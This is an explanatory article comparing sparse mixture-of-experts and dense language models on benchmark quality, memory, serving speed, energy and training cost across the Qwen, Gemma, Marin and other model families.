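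An outside test gave a similar result. *BeyondBench* (2025) tests reasoning in a way that keeps models from benefiting from problems they saw in training. The sparse model scored 69.0 overall and the dense 14B model 66.3, with margins of error of 1.4 and 1.8 points. A dense Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, slightly more than the sparse model activates, scored 58.6. On this test, the sparse model is therefore equivalent to a dense model with at least about 14 billion parameters, while the square-root rule gives 10 billion.

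Alibaba Cloud published results on many more tests for the Qwen3.5 generation. The dense Qwen3.5-27B beat the sparse Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 24 of 29 text tests and on 16 of 22 tests with images or video. The table gives the dense model's average lead on the text tests, in points. For comparison, the last column gives the improvement from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model with the same total and active parameter counts. The table omits one test that uses a different scale.

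| Type of test | Number of tests | Dense lead within Qwen3.5 | Gain from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.6, both sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming with tools | 9 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| Other tasks with tools | 7 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Science, mathematics and short programs | 8 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Exam knowledge | 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The dense model's lead is smallest on knowledge. One would expect this if recall depends mainly on total parameters, because the sparse model has more of them. However, the exam questions are not a very sensitive test of recall, because both models score above 90 on two of the four sets and many of the questions also require reasoning. On SimpleVQA, a set of short factual questions about images, the sparse model led by 58.3 to 56.0.

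Tasks with tools require a model to take many steps in a row, such as reading files, running commands and correcting its mistakes. Small differences in reliability can add up over these steps, which may be why the dense model's lead is larger on such tasks. But the results vary widely between tests. The dense model led by 12.7 points on VITA-Bench and trailed by 0.5 on TAU3-Bench, though both test general skill with tools.

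### What a newer generation adds

The last column of the table shows that newer training raised the sparse model's programming score by more than the dense model of the same generation led it. Part of both differences comes from SkillsBench, on which Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored only 4.4, compared with 27.2 for the dense model and 28.7 for the newer sparse model. Without that test, the dense model's lead falls to 3.4 points and the gain from newer training falls to 5.3, so the gain is still larger.

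For the other three types of test, architecture made more difference than generation. The newer sparse model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, beat the older dense one, Qwen3.5-27B, on seven of ten programming tests with tools, but on only five of the other 19 text tests. Its best-known win is on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, where it scored 51.5 and the older dense model scored 41.6. Alibaba announced the model as a rival to larger dense ones mainly because of its programming, which is also where the newer training helped most.

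Later in April 2026, Alibaba released a dense model from the newer generation. The next table combines the results in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* with those for the older models. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, and GPQA Diamond tests it on difficult science questions.

| Test | Qwen3.5-27B (dense) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.6-27B (dense) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
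|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.0 | 70.0 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 73.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.2 | 44.6 | 50.9 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6 | 40.5 | 52.5 | 59.3 | 51.5 |
| SkillsBench | 27.2 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 48.2 | 28.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 85.5 | 84.2 | – | 87.8 | 86.0 |

The dense Qwen3.6 model beats the sparse one on all five tests, by 1.8 points on the science questions and by 3.8 to 19.5 on the programming tests. It also has fewer total parameters, 27 billion instead of 35 billion. This agrees with Ludziejewski and colleagues' prediction that a dense model wins when memory is limited and training compute is plentiful, although Alibaba has not said how much compute either model used. The sparse model, however, needs only about a ninth as much computation per token.

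Alibaba Cloud emphasises that the dense Qwen3.6-27B also beats the sparse Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has almost 15 times as many total parameters. The result is less surprising than that ratio makes it seem, because the dense model is newer and uses 27 billion parameters for each token, compared with 17 billion for the sparse model.

Qwen3.5-27B is a fairer comparison for the 397B model because both belong to the same generation. The sparse model scored 10.9 points higher on Terminal-Bench and 2.8 points higher on SkillsBench with 37% fewer active parameters, so its hundreds of billions of extra stored parameters probably helped with more than factual recall. They brought almost no benefit in repairing software faults, since the two models scored within about a point of each other on both SWE-bench tests, even though the dense model has only a fifteenth as many stored parameters.

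### Gemma 4 has dense models on both sides

Comparing one sparse model with one dense model can show which is better, but not what size of dense model would match the sparse one. The Gemma 4 family allows a rough estimate because it includes several dense models. Its sparse model, 26B-A4B, has 3.8 billion active parameters. Its dense models include E4B, which has 4.5 billion parameters excluding some of its embedding tables, and two others with 12 billion and 31 billion.

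The next table uses scores from the Gemma Team. All the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The last column estimates how large a dense model would need to be to match the mixture-of-experts model's score. The estimates are interpolated between the 12B and 31B models, assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of size.

| Test | E4B | 12B | 26B-A4B | 31B | Equivalent dense size |
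|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 42.5 | 77.5 | 88.3 | 89.2 | 29B |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 69.4 | 77.2 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 23B |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short programs) | 52.0 | 72.0 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 22B |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 58.6 | 78.8 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 22B |
| Big Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 33.1 | 53.0 | 64.8 | 74.4 | 20B |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 940 | 1659 | 1718 | 2150 | 13B |
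| MRCR v2 (retrieval from long texts) | 25.4 | 43.4 | 44.1 | 66.4 | 12B |
| Tau2 telecom (customer service with tools) | 18.4 | 54.4 | 43.0 | 69.3 | below 12B |
| Terminal Bench Hard (command line) | 8.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 36.0 | below 12B |

The sparse model beats E4B on all nine of these tests, often by a wide margin, even though E4B has slightly more active parameters, so the sparse model's idle experts are clearly useful. The dense 31B model beats the sparse model on all nine, as it does on 16 of the 17 text tests in the report. A dense model that matched the sparse one would therefore be between these two in size, but the estimate ranges from less than 12 billion to 29 billion parameters depending on the test. The square-root rule's estimate of 10 billion is much too low for the exam-style tests and about right for the tasks with tools.

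Some of the estimates are uncertain. The sparse model and the 31B model both score close to 90 on AIME, so the test is little use for comparing them. Unlike the others, the 12B model processes images and sound without separate encoders. The Gemma Team also included audio in the 12B model's training data but not in the data for the two larger models. If these differences weakened the 12B model's performance on text, the estimates are too high.

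The sparse model's weak result on long texts may have little to do with its experts. As a model reads, it stores attention data for every earlier token. For 32,000 tokens, this data takes up 1.10 gigabytes in the 31B model but only 0.28 gigabytes in each of the sparse and 12B models, which score nearly the same on long texts. The 31B model may therefore do better because its attention layers can hold more information, and a designer could have given the sparse model the same capacity.

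Users show little preference between the two larger models. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the 31B model had a rating of 1451 in June 2026 and the sparse model 1438, each with a margin of 8 points. At that gap, the 31B model should win about 52% of their direct contests. Gemma 3 27B had a rating of 1366, so both Gemma 4 models would beat the older dense model about 60% of the time. For the kinds of request people make on Arena, moving from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 made much more difference than choosing the dense model over the sparse one.

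Arena ratings may also make models look more alike than they are. The sparse Gemma model is only 6 points below Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has about four times as many active parameters and 15 times as many in total. Most visitors ask questions that a model can answer in a single reply, and few of these questions need the abilities that separate the models on Terminal-Bench.

### Scores from a rival's laboratory

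Alibaba Cloud's announcement of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also listed scores for the two larger Gemma 4 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the dense Gemma 4 31B scored 52.0, the sparse Gemma model 17.4, and Alibaba's own sparse model 73.4. Taken at face value, the two Gemma scores would mean that a sparse model can be only a third as good at repairing software as a dense model from the same family.

Alibaba ran this test with an internal scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and passes the results back. A model can fail in an unfamiliar scaffold because it formats its commands incorrectly, even if it could have found the fault. Alibaba presumably developed its models with this scaffold or similar ones. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it used a scaffold from outside the company, and the Gemma models were much closer, at 42.9 and 34.2. Two other tests in the announcement, QwenClawBench and QwenWebBench,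 are internal Alibaba benchmarks.

Still, Alibaba's scaffold may not explain the whole gap between the Gemma models. Google's own figures for Terminal Bench Hard show a similarly large gap, with 36 for the dense model and 14 for the sparse one. The SWE-bench result is a poor measure of how much worse the sparse model is, but it correctly places it below the dense one.

The exam-style scores are more trustworthy. Alibaba's figures for both Gemma models are identical to those Google published on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2026 and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions from many fields). The scores give some support to Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rivals Gemma 4 31B. The two tied at 85.2 on MMLU-Pro, and Qwen led by 86.0 to 84.3 on GPQA Diamond and by 80.4 to 80.0 on LiveCodeBench. The sparse model matches a dense 31B model on these tests with about a tenth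 of the active parameters, but the models come from different companies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mixture-of-experts design.

### An outside test with short answers

Independent evaluations don't depend on a developer's choice of tests and scaffolds, but they have other problems. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) tested seven open models, including the sparse Gemma model and Gemma 4 E4B, as well as Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Qwen3-8B. The questions covered school mathematics (GSM8K), the easier problems in MATH, science (ARC-Challenge) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Each model answered 238 questions from each set, with the prompt written in three different ways.

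They combined the four results into a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on mathematics. With its best prompt, the sparse Gemma model scored 0.776 and the dense E4B 0.758. The difference was not statistically significant, and E4B scored higher when all four sets had equal weight. Among the Qwen models, the dense 8B model did slightly better in mathematics. Its best scores were 0.819 on GSM8K and 0.639 on MATH, against 0.807 and 0.613 for the sparse model. The differences are about three questions out of 238 on GSM8K and six out of 238 on MATH.

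These results seem to contradict both developers. The Gemma Team found the sparse model 46 points ahead of E4B on AIME 2026, and on BeyondBench Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored even the dense 14B model. But Manik and Wang allowed at most 512 tokens for an answer on GSM8K, 1,024 on MATH and 256 on the other two sets. Reasoning models often write far more than that before answering. One dense model, Phi-4-Reasoning, gave no usable answer to at least 95% of the GSM8K questions. The problems are also fairly easy, so a stronger model's advantage is harder to detect. The study tested short answers to simple questions, and on those the sparse models had little or no advantage over dense ones with 4.5 to 8 billion parameters.

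The ranking of the Gemma models was also fragile. In an earlier version of the study, with about 100 questions per set, E4B ranked first, with 0.675 against 0.663 for the sparse model. Manik and Wang later found that option A was the correct answer to every TruthfulQA question they had prepared, so a model could score well by favouring the first option. After they shuffled the options and enlarged the samples, the sparse model scored higher than E4B.

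### The models of late 2026

On 4 December 2026, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first open model of its Qwen4 generation. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) that the new model beat the dense Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, on ten of the 12 tests that Alibaba published. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score over many difficult tests, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave the new model 25 points and the dense model 20.

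Qwen4-35B-A3B is the clearest recent case of a sparse model that activates few parameters and beats a well-regarded dense one, but the "35B" in its name counts only the main language model. Qwen's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 57 billion parameters. The other 22 billion include about 20 billion in n-gram embeddings and 2 billion in a module that predicts several tokens at once. N-gram embeddings are tables of vectors for short sequences of tokens. The model looks up the entries that match its text, which takes almost no arithmetic, so the tables add stored parameters without adding much computation, as inactive experts do. Faisal (2026) reports in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* that about 3.8 billion parameters are active.

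The sparse model stores more than twice as many parameters as the dense one it beat, is newer, and has a different kind of attention. Alibaba had not released a dense Qwen4-27B by early December, so there is no dense model of the same generation to compare it with. In the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 generations, the dense 27B model beat the sparse 35B model at most tasks. If the same holds for Qwen4, a dense version would score above 25.

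The new model beat Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model with around a hundred billion parameters, on six of the 12 tests. It led by 61.8 to 58.7 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and by 47.4 to 34.8 on a test of medical reasoning. It trailed well behind on FrontierCode, another programming test, by 16.1 to 27.1. An average over the 12 tests would hide differences of this size in both directions.

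Two days before Qwen4-35B-A3B appeared, the record for its class was held by another sparse model, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB. In an article of 2 December, Artificial Analysis gives it 11 points on the index with 2.77 billion active parameters. Muse Glimmer, a dense 30B model from Meta with about eleven times as many active parameters, has 6 points. Other dense models of similar size score much higher than Muse Glimmer, so this comparison is weak evidence for sparse models. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 20 points for a dense 33B model from a Chinese recruitment company, the same score as for Qwen3.8-27B.

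The next table lists most of these models along with three others. A dash means that the source gives no token count.

| Model | Total | Active | Training tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 57B | 3.8B | – | Index: 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (dense) | 27B | 27B | – | Index: 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B (dense) | 33B | 33B | – | Index: 20 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 36B | about 4B | – | Index: 14 |
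| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15B | 2.77B | – | Index: 11 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (dense) | 30B | 30B | – | Index: 6 |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base | 80B | 3B | 17.5 trillion | IMO-AnswerBench: 88.7%, eight attempts |
| Ripple-65B Preview (dense) | 65B | 65B | – | TerminalBench 2.1: 80.52 |

The three dense models with 27 to 33 billion parameters span 14 points on the index, and the two sparse models with about 4 billion active parameters differ by 11. Data and training methods evidently matter so much that one can find a pair of models to support almost any claim about sparse and dense architectures. All index scores in the table come from version 5. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives that dense model 52 points on version 4.1.1, so mixing versions would make comparisons even more misleading.

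AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, takes off points for wrong answers, so a model can do well by declining to answer. MiniCPM5 scored −2 and Qwen3.8-27B scored −6, but this doesn't show that a model with 15 billion total parameters knows more than one with 27 billion. Nanbeige's model also scored better than Qwen3.8-27B, at −4, although Artificial Analysis found that it answered only 12% of the questions correctly, against 17% for the Qwen model. It declined to answer 71% of them. The scores therefore don't conflict with the evidence that total parameters limit how much a model can recall.

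Yandex's AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base is one of the few recent models with a published token count. Faisal reports that Yandex trained it from scratch on 17.5 trillion tokens, with 512 experts in each sparse layer. That is almost 6,000 tokens per active parameter and about 220 per total parameter. By the usual formula, training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, less than half the estimate for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

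AliceAI scored 86.5% and 67.9% on two Russian-language tests of factual knowledge, beating the base version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, on both. AliceAI probably won despite having far fewer total parameters because Yandex trained it on more Russian text, and a model can't store facts it has never seen. Yandex also created both tests. AliceAI's 88.7% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, isn't comparable with the 78.9 that Alibaba reported for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because AliceAI's score counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is correct. These results include no dense Yandex model of the same generation, so they don't show how large a dense model AliceAI can match.

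One recent result favors a dense model. The American company Ricursive Intelligence reported that its Ripple-65B Preview scored 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1 (O'Shei, 2026, *Dense 65B models challenge MoE on agentic coding*), slightly ahead of two much larger American open models, Reflection Beam (501 billion parameters) and Meta's Muse Spark Open (816 billion). Ricursive attributes its low training cost of $32 million partly to experiments on small models and to synthetic environments for reinforcement learning. It also says it needed one-seventieth as many practice attempts as Reflection Beam.

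Ripple, a dense model, has fewer total parameters than its two rivals. The leading sparse models on the Arena list with 744 billion to 1.6 trillion total parameters activate 32 to 49 billion of them per token. If the two rivals have similar proportions, Ripple does more computation per token than either. Its score fits the pattern in the Qwen and Gemma families, where models with more active parameters usually did better at long tasks with tools, but training aimed at such tasks could explain the score just as well.

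## What does a sparse model cost to store and run?

A 35B-A3B model does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense 3B model but takes up nearly twelve times as much memory. Its speed depends mostly on how many requests the hardware handles at once. With one user, it can run almost as fast as the dense 3B model, but with a few dozen it can be as slow as a dense model nine times that size. In training, moving data between chips offsets part of the saving in arithmetic.

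### Memory for the weights

Developers usually release models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. At that precision, a 35B-A3B model with all its experts takes up 70 gigabytes, compared with 54 gigabytes for a dense 27B model and 6 gigabytes for a dense 3B model.

The rest of a card's memory holds the attention data for each conversation. On a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes, the sparse model leaves 10 gigabytes for this, while the dense 27B model leaves 26 gigabytes and the dense 3B model leaves 74. With less room, the card can handle fewer or shorter conversations at a time. Compressing the weights to four bits each cuts all three models to a quarter of their size, usually with some loss of quality. The sparse model's weights then take up 17.5 gigabytes and fit on a consumer card with 24 gigabytes.

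*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-30B-A3B with the dense Qwen3-4B, which has slightly more active parameters. The sparse model used about 70 gigabytes of memory and the dense one about 17, including memory reserved by the serving software. The sparse model generated 4,618 tokens a second and the dense one 12,767. On 256 school mathematics problems, the sparse model solved 240 and the dense one 237. The gap would probably be wider on harder problems.

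### Why speed depends on the number of users

A model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read weights from memory. With few users, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic. When a sparse model with about 3B active parameters serves one user, the chip reads only the chosen experts and the weights outside the experts, about 6 gigabytes per token at 16 bits. That is about the same as for a dense 3B model and a ninth as much as for a dense 27B model.

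When several users share the model, the chip processes one token for each of them in the same step. A dense model reads its weights once for the whole batch. In a sparse model, each token may need different experts. If the router picks *k* of *E* experts evenly and independently for each of *B* tokens, the expected share of experts that the chip has to read is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{E}\right)^{B}$$

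If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, the probability that a given expert is unused is 0.969 for one token and 0.36 for a batch of 32, so the batch uses 64% of the experts on average. The table gives the weights read per step, assuming that 66 of the sparse model's 70 gigabytes are in its experts.

| Tokens per step | Share of experts read | Sparse 35B-A3B | Dense 27B | Dense 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
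| 1 | 3% | 6 GB | 54 GB | 6 GB |
| 8 | 22% | 19 GB | 54 GB | 6 GB |
| 32 | 64% | 46 GB | 54 GB | 6 GB |
| 64 | 87% | 61 GB | 54 GB | 6 GB |
| 128 | 98% | 69 GB | 54 GB | 6 GB |

At about 45 simultaneous users, the sparse model reads as much from memory as the dense 27B model, and with more users it reads more. Real routers spread tokens less evenly than this estimate assumes, so the crossover comes at a somewhat higher number of users. In *SlimWise*, Park, Jeun and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that a batch of 64 used about 75% of the model's expert weights, compared with the 87% predicted for even routing. At their largest batch size, it used nearly all of them.

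With still larger batches, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. On Nvidia's H100 chip, this happens at roughly 300 tokens per step for a dense model and about 3,500 for the sparse model, because the sparse model does a twelfth as much arithmetic for each weight it reads. *The economics of speculative decoding* (Inference blog, 2026) describes the same effect in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which needs a batch about 37 times as large as a dense model does to reach that point.

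On these figures, the 35B-A3B model runs faster than the dense 27B model below 45 tokens per step and above about 390. In between, it takes up to 30% longer. At 3,500 tokens per step, it takes about a ninth of the time, but a service handling long conversations may never reach batches that large, because each conversation takes up memory. When the model processes a prompt, it handles all the tokens together, so arithmetic usually determines the time, and the sparse model gets nearly the full benefit of its small active size.

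Counting weights exaggerates the sparse model's speed advantage for a single user, however. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists speeds on one H100 with eight bits per weight: about 155 tokens a second for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 97 for a dense 14B model and 46 for a dense 32B model. It doesn't give the batch size, but speeds this low suggest one request at a time. The sparse model reads about a tenth as many weights as the 32B model but is only 3.4 times as fast. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) also found that the volume of weights alone does not explain how long a chip takes for a single token.

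### Epoch AI's rule of thumb

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated what size of dense model would cost as much to run as a given sparse one. When the model reads prompts or generates slowly for very many users, only the active parameters matter. For fast generation with short texts, Epoch AI takes a weighted geometric mean of three factors: reading weights (half), passing through the layers one after another (a quarter) and sending data between chips (a quarter).

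Its main example is GPT-4, which it takes to have 1.8 trillion total parameters and the arithmetic cost of a dense 275B model. GPT-4 reads as many weights as a dense 1,800B model, has about the depth of a 400B model and sends as much data between chips as a 635B model. The combined estimate is

$$1800^{0.5} \times 400^{0.25} \times 635^{0.25} \approx 950 \text{ billion parameters}$$

As a rule of thumb, a sparse model that uses one in eight of its experts costs about as much as a dense model half its total size, and one that uses one in four costs about as much as a dense model 65% of its size. In general, the size of the equally costly dense model is the sparse model's total size multiplied by *k*^0.63 / *E*^0.44, where *k* is the number of active experts and *E* is the total number of experts. For a 35B model with 8 of 256 experts active, that is about 11 billion parameters.

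Applying the formula here is a long extrapolation, because Epoch AI built it around models with 8 or 16 large experts. A 35B model also fits on one card, so it has no traffic between chips. During generation, the number of weights read matters more. Depending on the batch, the model can read as many weights as a dense model with anywhere from 3 to 35 billion parameters.

### Dense models of equal quality

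Epoch AI compares costs without asking how good the models are. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), in *The qs Inequality*, compare a sparse model with a dense one of equal quality and conclude that the dense one is usually cheaper to run. They write *s* for the active share of experts and *q* for the number of times larger than the sparse model's active part the dense model has to be. Once a batch uses every expert, the sparse model reads more weights per token if

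$$qs < 1$$

The product *qs* is the equivalent dense size divided by the sparse model's total size. This ratio is below 1 in nearly all controlled comparisons, so the condition holds for almost any sparse model that serves a moderately large batch.

For DeepSeek-V3, which activates 8 of 256 experts, Adhinarayanan and Jayasena set *q* to 5 and calculated how fast 64 chips would generate text.

| Length of each text | Sparse model's batch | Dense model's speed relative to the sparse one |
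|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 31,349 | 2.1 times |
| 16,000 tokens | 1,959 | 5.3 times |
| 128,000 tokens | 244 | 4.5 times |
| 16 million tokens | 1 | equal |

With short texts, the sparse model's computation takes a tenth as long as the dense model's, but sending tokens to experts on other chips takes 17 times as long as that computation. With long texts, stored attention data limits the batch size, so reading the experts' weights takes most of the time.

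These speeds are estimates from a cost model, not measurements, and the dense model in the comparison looks too small. It has 105 billion parameters, which is five times 8/256 of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. But DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion parameters, including its attention layers and shared experts, and five times that is 185 billion. A dense model of that size would have a smaller lead. The result for short texts also depends on how well the software can send data while the chips compute.

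### Training across many chips

Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because each weight must be stored with a gradient and other data used to update it. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, gives a figure of 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, Marin's largest model, with 535 billion total and 23 billion active parameters, needs about 8.6 terabytes, more than 40 times what one of the chips used to train it can hold. The model therefore has to be split among chips that exchange data throughout training.

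The team first planned a model with 360 billion parameters, the largest that fitted in one rack of chips. Each chip would have collected a layer's weights from the others just before using them. This works well inside a rack, where a chip can send 900 gigabytes a second, but the links between racks carry only 50 gigabytes a second. The team switched to expert parallelism, which keeps each expert on its own chip, sends the tokens' vectors there and returns the results. This made room for 535 billion parameters with the same active size. Shrinking the vectors from 6,144 to 3,072 numbers before sending them halved the traffic.

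Uneven expert loads also cause delays, because if one chip holds popular experts, the others have to wait for it. Marin's initial method set aside a fixed amount of space for each chip's incoming tokens and dropped any excess, which came to 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts.

With this method, the run reached 21.5% hardware utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into calculations the model needs. By the usual formula, training on 18 trillion tokens takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The run's 768 chips could do that in about 17 days at peak speed, but would need about 77 at 21.5%. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that training finished on 5 November. The team switched partway through to a method that lets chips exchange messages of unequal size, so neither percentage describes the whole run. Dial writes that utilisation influenced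 the design more than learning efficiency or the speed of the finished model did.

According to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), an earlier Marin model with 129 billion total and 16 billion active parameters should have trained 6.7 times as fast as the project's dense recipe, based on operation counts. On the actual hardware, it trained 3.6 times as fast. That is still a large gain, but the operation counts overstated it by 86%.

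### The best sparsity for a real cluster

Sarkar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, included such losses in a scaling law. They trained about 150 sparse models with 0.1 to 2.7 billion active and up to 79 billion total parameters, and fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{8.46}{N^{0.105}} + \frac{88.3}{D^{0.207}} + \frac{0.183}{(1-S)^{0.125}} + \frac{0.712}{(1-S)^{0.557} N^{0.170} G^{0.951}} + 0.313$$

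Here *N* is the total number of parameters, *S* is the share of them that is inactive, and *G* is the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the width of an expert. Both terms that contain *S* rise as the model gets sparser, but at a fixed number of operations the extra parameters and tokens more than offset the increase.

The researchers then replaced the fixed number of operations with the number that a cluster can deliver in a given time:

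$$C_{\text{deliverable}} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{time} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation depends on the design. The researchers measured how fast the hardware does each part of the work and built a model that predicts utilisation with an average error below 15%. On 512 chips, their sparsest design takes 1.7 times as long per operation as their least sparse one.

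With this change, the best sparsity is now below the highest one tested. For 256 chips and 20 days, the best design has 14.5 billion active parameters out of about 330 billion, and trains on 1.4 trillion tokens at a predicted utilisation of 12.4%. A less sparse design could do 58% more operations in the same time but would end with a higher loss. For clusters of 128 to 1,024 chips and training runs of 10 to 40 days, the best share of inactive parameters stayed between 91.5% and 96.3%, with no steady trend. Marin's 535B model, at 95.7%, is within that range.

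The team tested the predictions by training four larger models.

| Active | Total | Inactive share | Predicted utilisation | Measured, relative to the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5B | 250B | 96.6% | 14.0% | 0.84 |
| 5.6B | 126B | 95.6% | 11.6% | 0.69 |
| 8.5B | 66B | 87.2% | 21.8% | 0.91 |
| 7.3B | 66B | 88.9% | 23.3% | 1.00 |

The measured order matches the predicted one. At equal operations, the 126B model had the lowest loss for much of training. At equal hardware time, the 250B model overtook it much earlier, because the same hardware did about 1.2 times as many operations per second for the 250B model. This supports comparing models by hardware time instead of operations. However, it doesn't confirm that real clusters favour less sparse models, because the 250B model is the sparser of the two and the 126B model's low utilisation probably comes from its narrower experts.

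The recommended designs also depend on the training software. Sarkar and colleagues used a fairly basic system, and a better one could make sparser models worthwhile. The design for 256 chips requires about 150 times as many operations as the largest run used to fit the law.

### Who gains from a sparse model?

A large service with plenty of memory benefits most reliably from a sparse model, because it can spread the experts over many chips, fill large batches and process many long prompts. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B used 3.56 times less energy per token than a dense 32B model on Nvidia's B200 chips. The larger Qwen3-235B-A22B used more energy per token than the dense model, even though it has fewer active parameters, because its weights need more chips.

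A service with a few dozen users on one or two cards gains less, because it reads most of the experts at every step but cannot fill large batches. Software can help. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) steers tokens towards experts that others in the batch already need, and cut latency by 39% in a 30B model with 16 tokens per step. Park and colleagues used all the experts to read the prompt but only half to generate the answer, which sped up generation by up to 1.81 times with little loss of accuracy. Without further training, though, the typical answer on a set of mathematics problems grew from about 2,400 to 5,800 tokens, which would cancel the speedup.

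A single user benefits from a sparse model if it fits on their graphics card. At four bits per weight, a 24-gigabyte card can hold either the 35B-A3B model or a dense 27B model. The sparse model answers much faster because it reads about 1.5 gigabytes of weights per token instead of 13.5, but the dense model from the same generation usually scores higher. Only the dense model fits on a 16-gigabyte card.

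Users can also keep part of a sparse model outside fast memory. *180B Parameters, 32GB of RAM* (Ziadé, 2026) describes running a 180-billion-parameter model by reading experts from a solid-state drive as needed. At four bits per weight, such a model takes up 90 gigabytes, so most of it has to stay on the drive when the machine has 32 gigabytes of RAM. Generation slows whenever the router picks an expert that isn't in memory, but a dense model of the same size would have to read most of its weights from the drive for every token.
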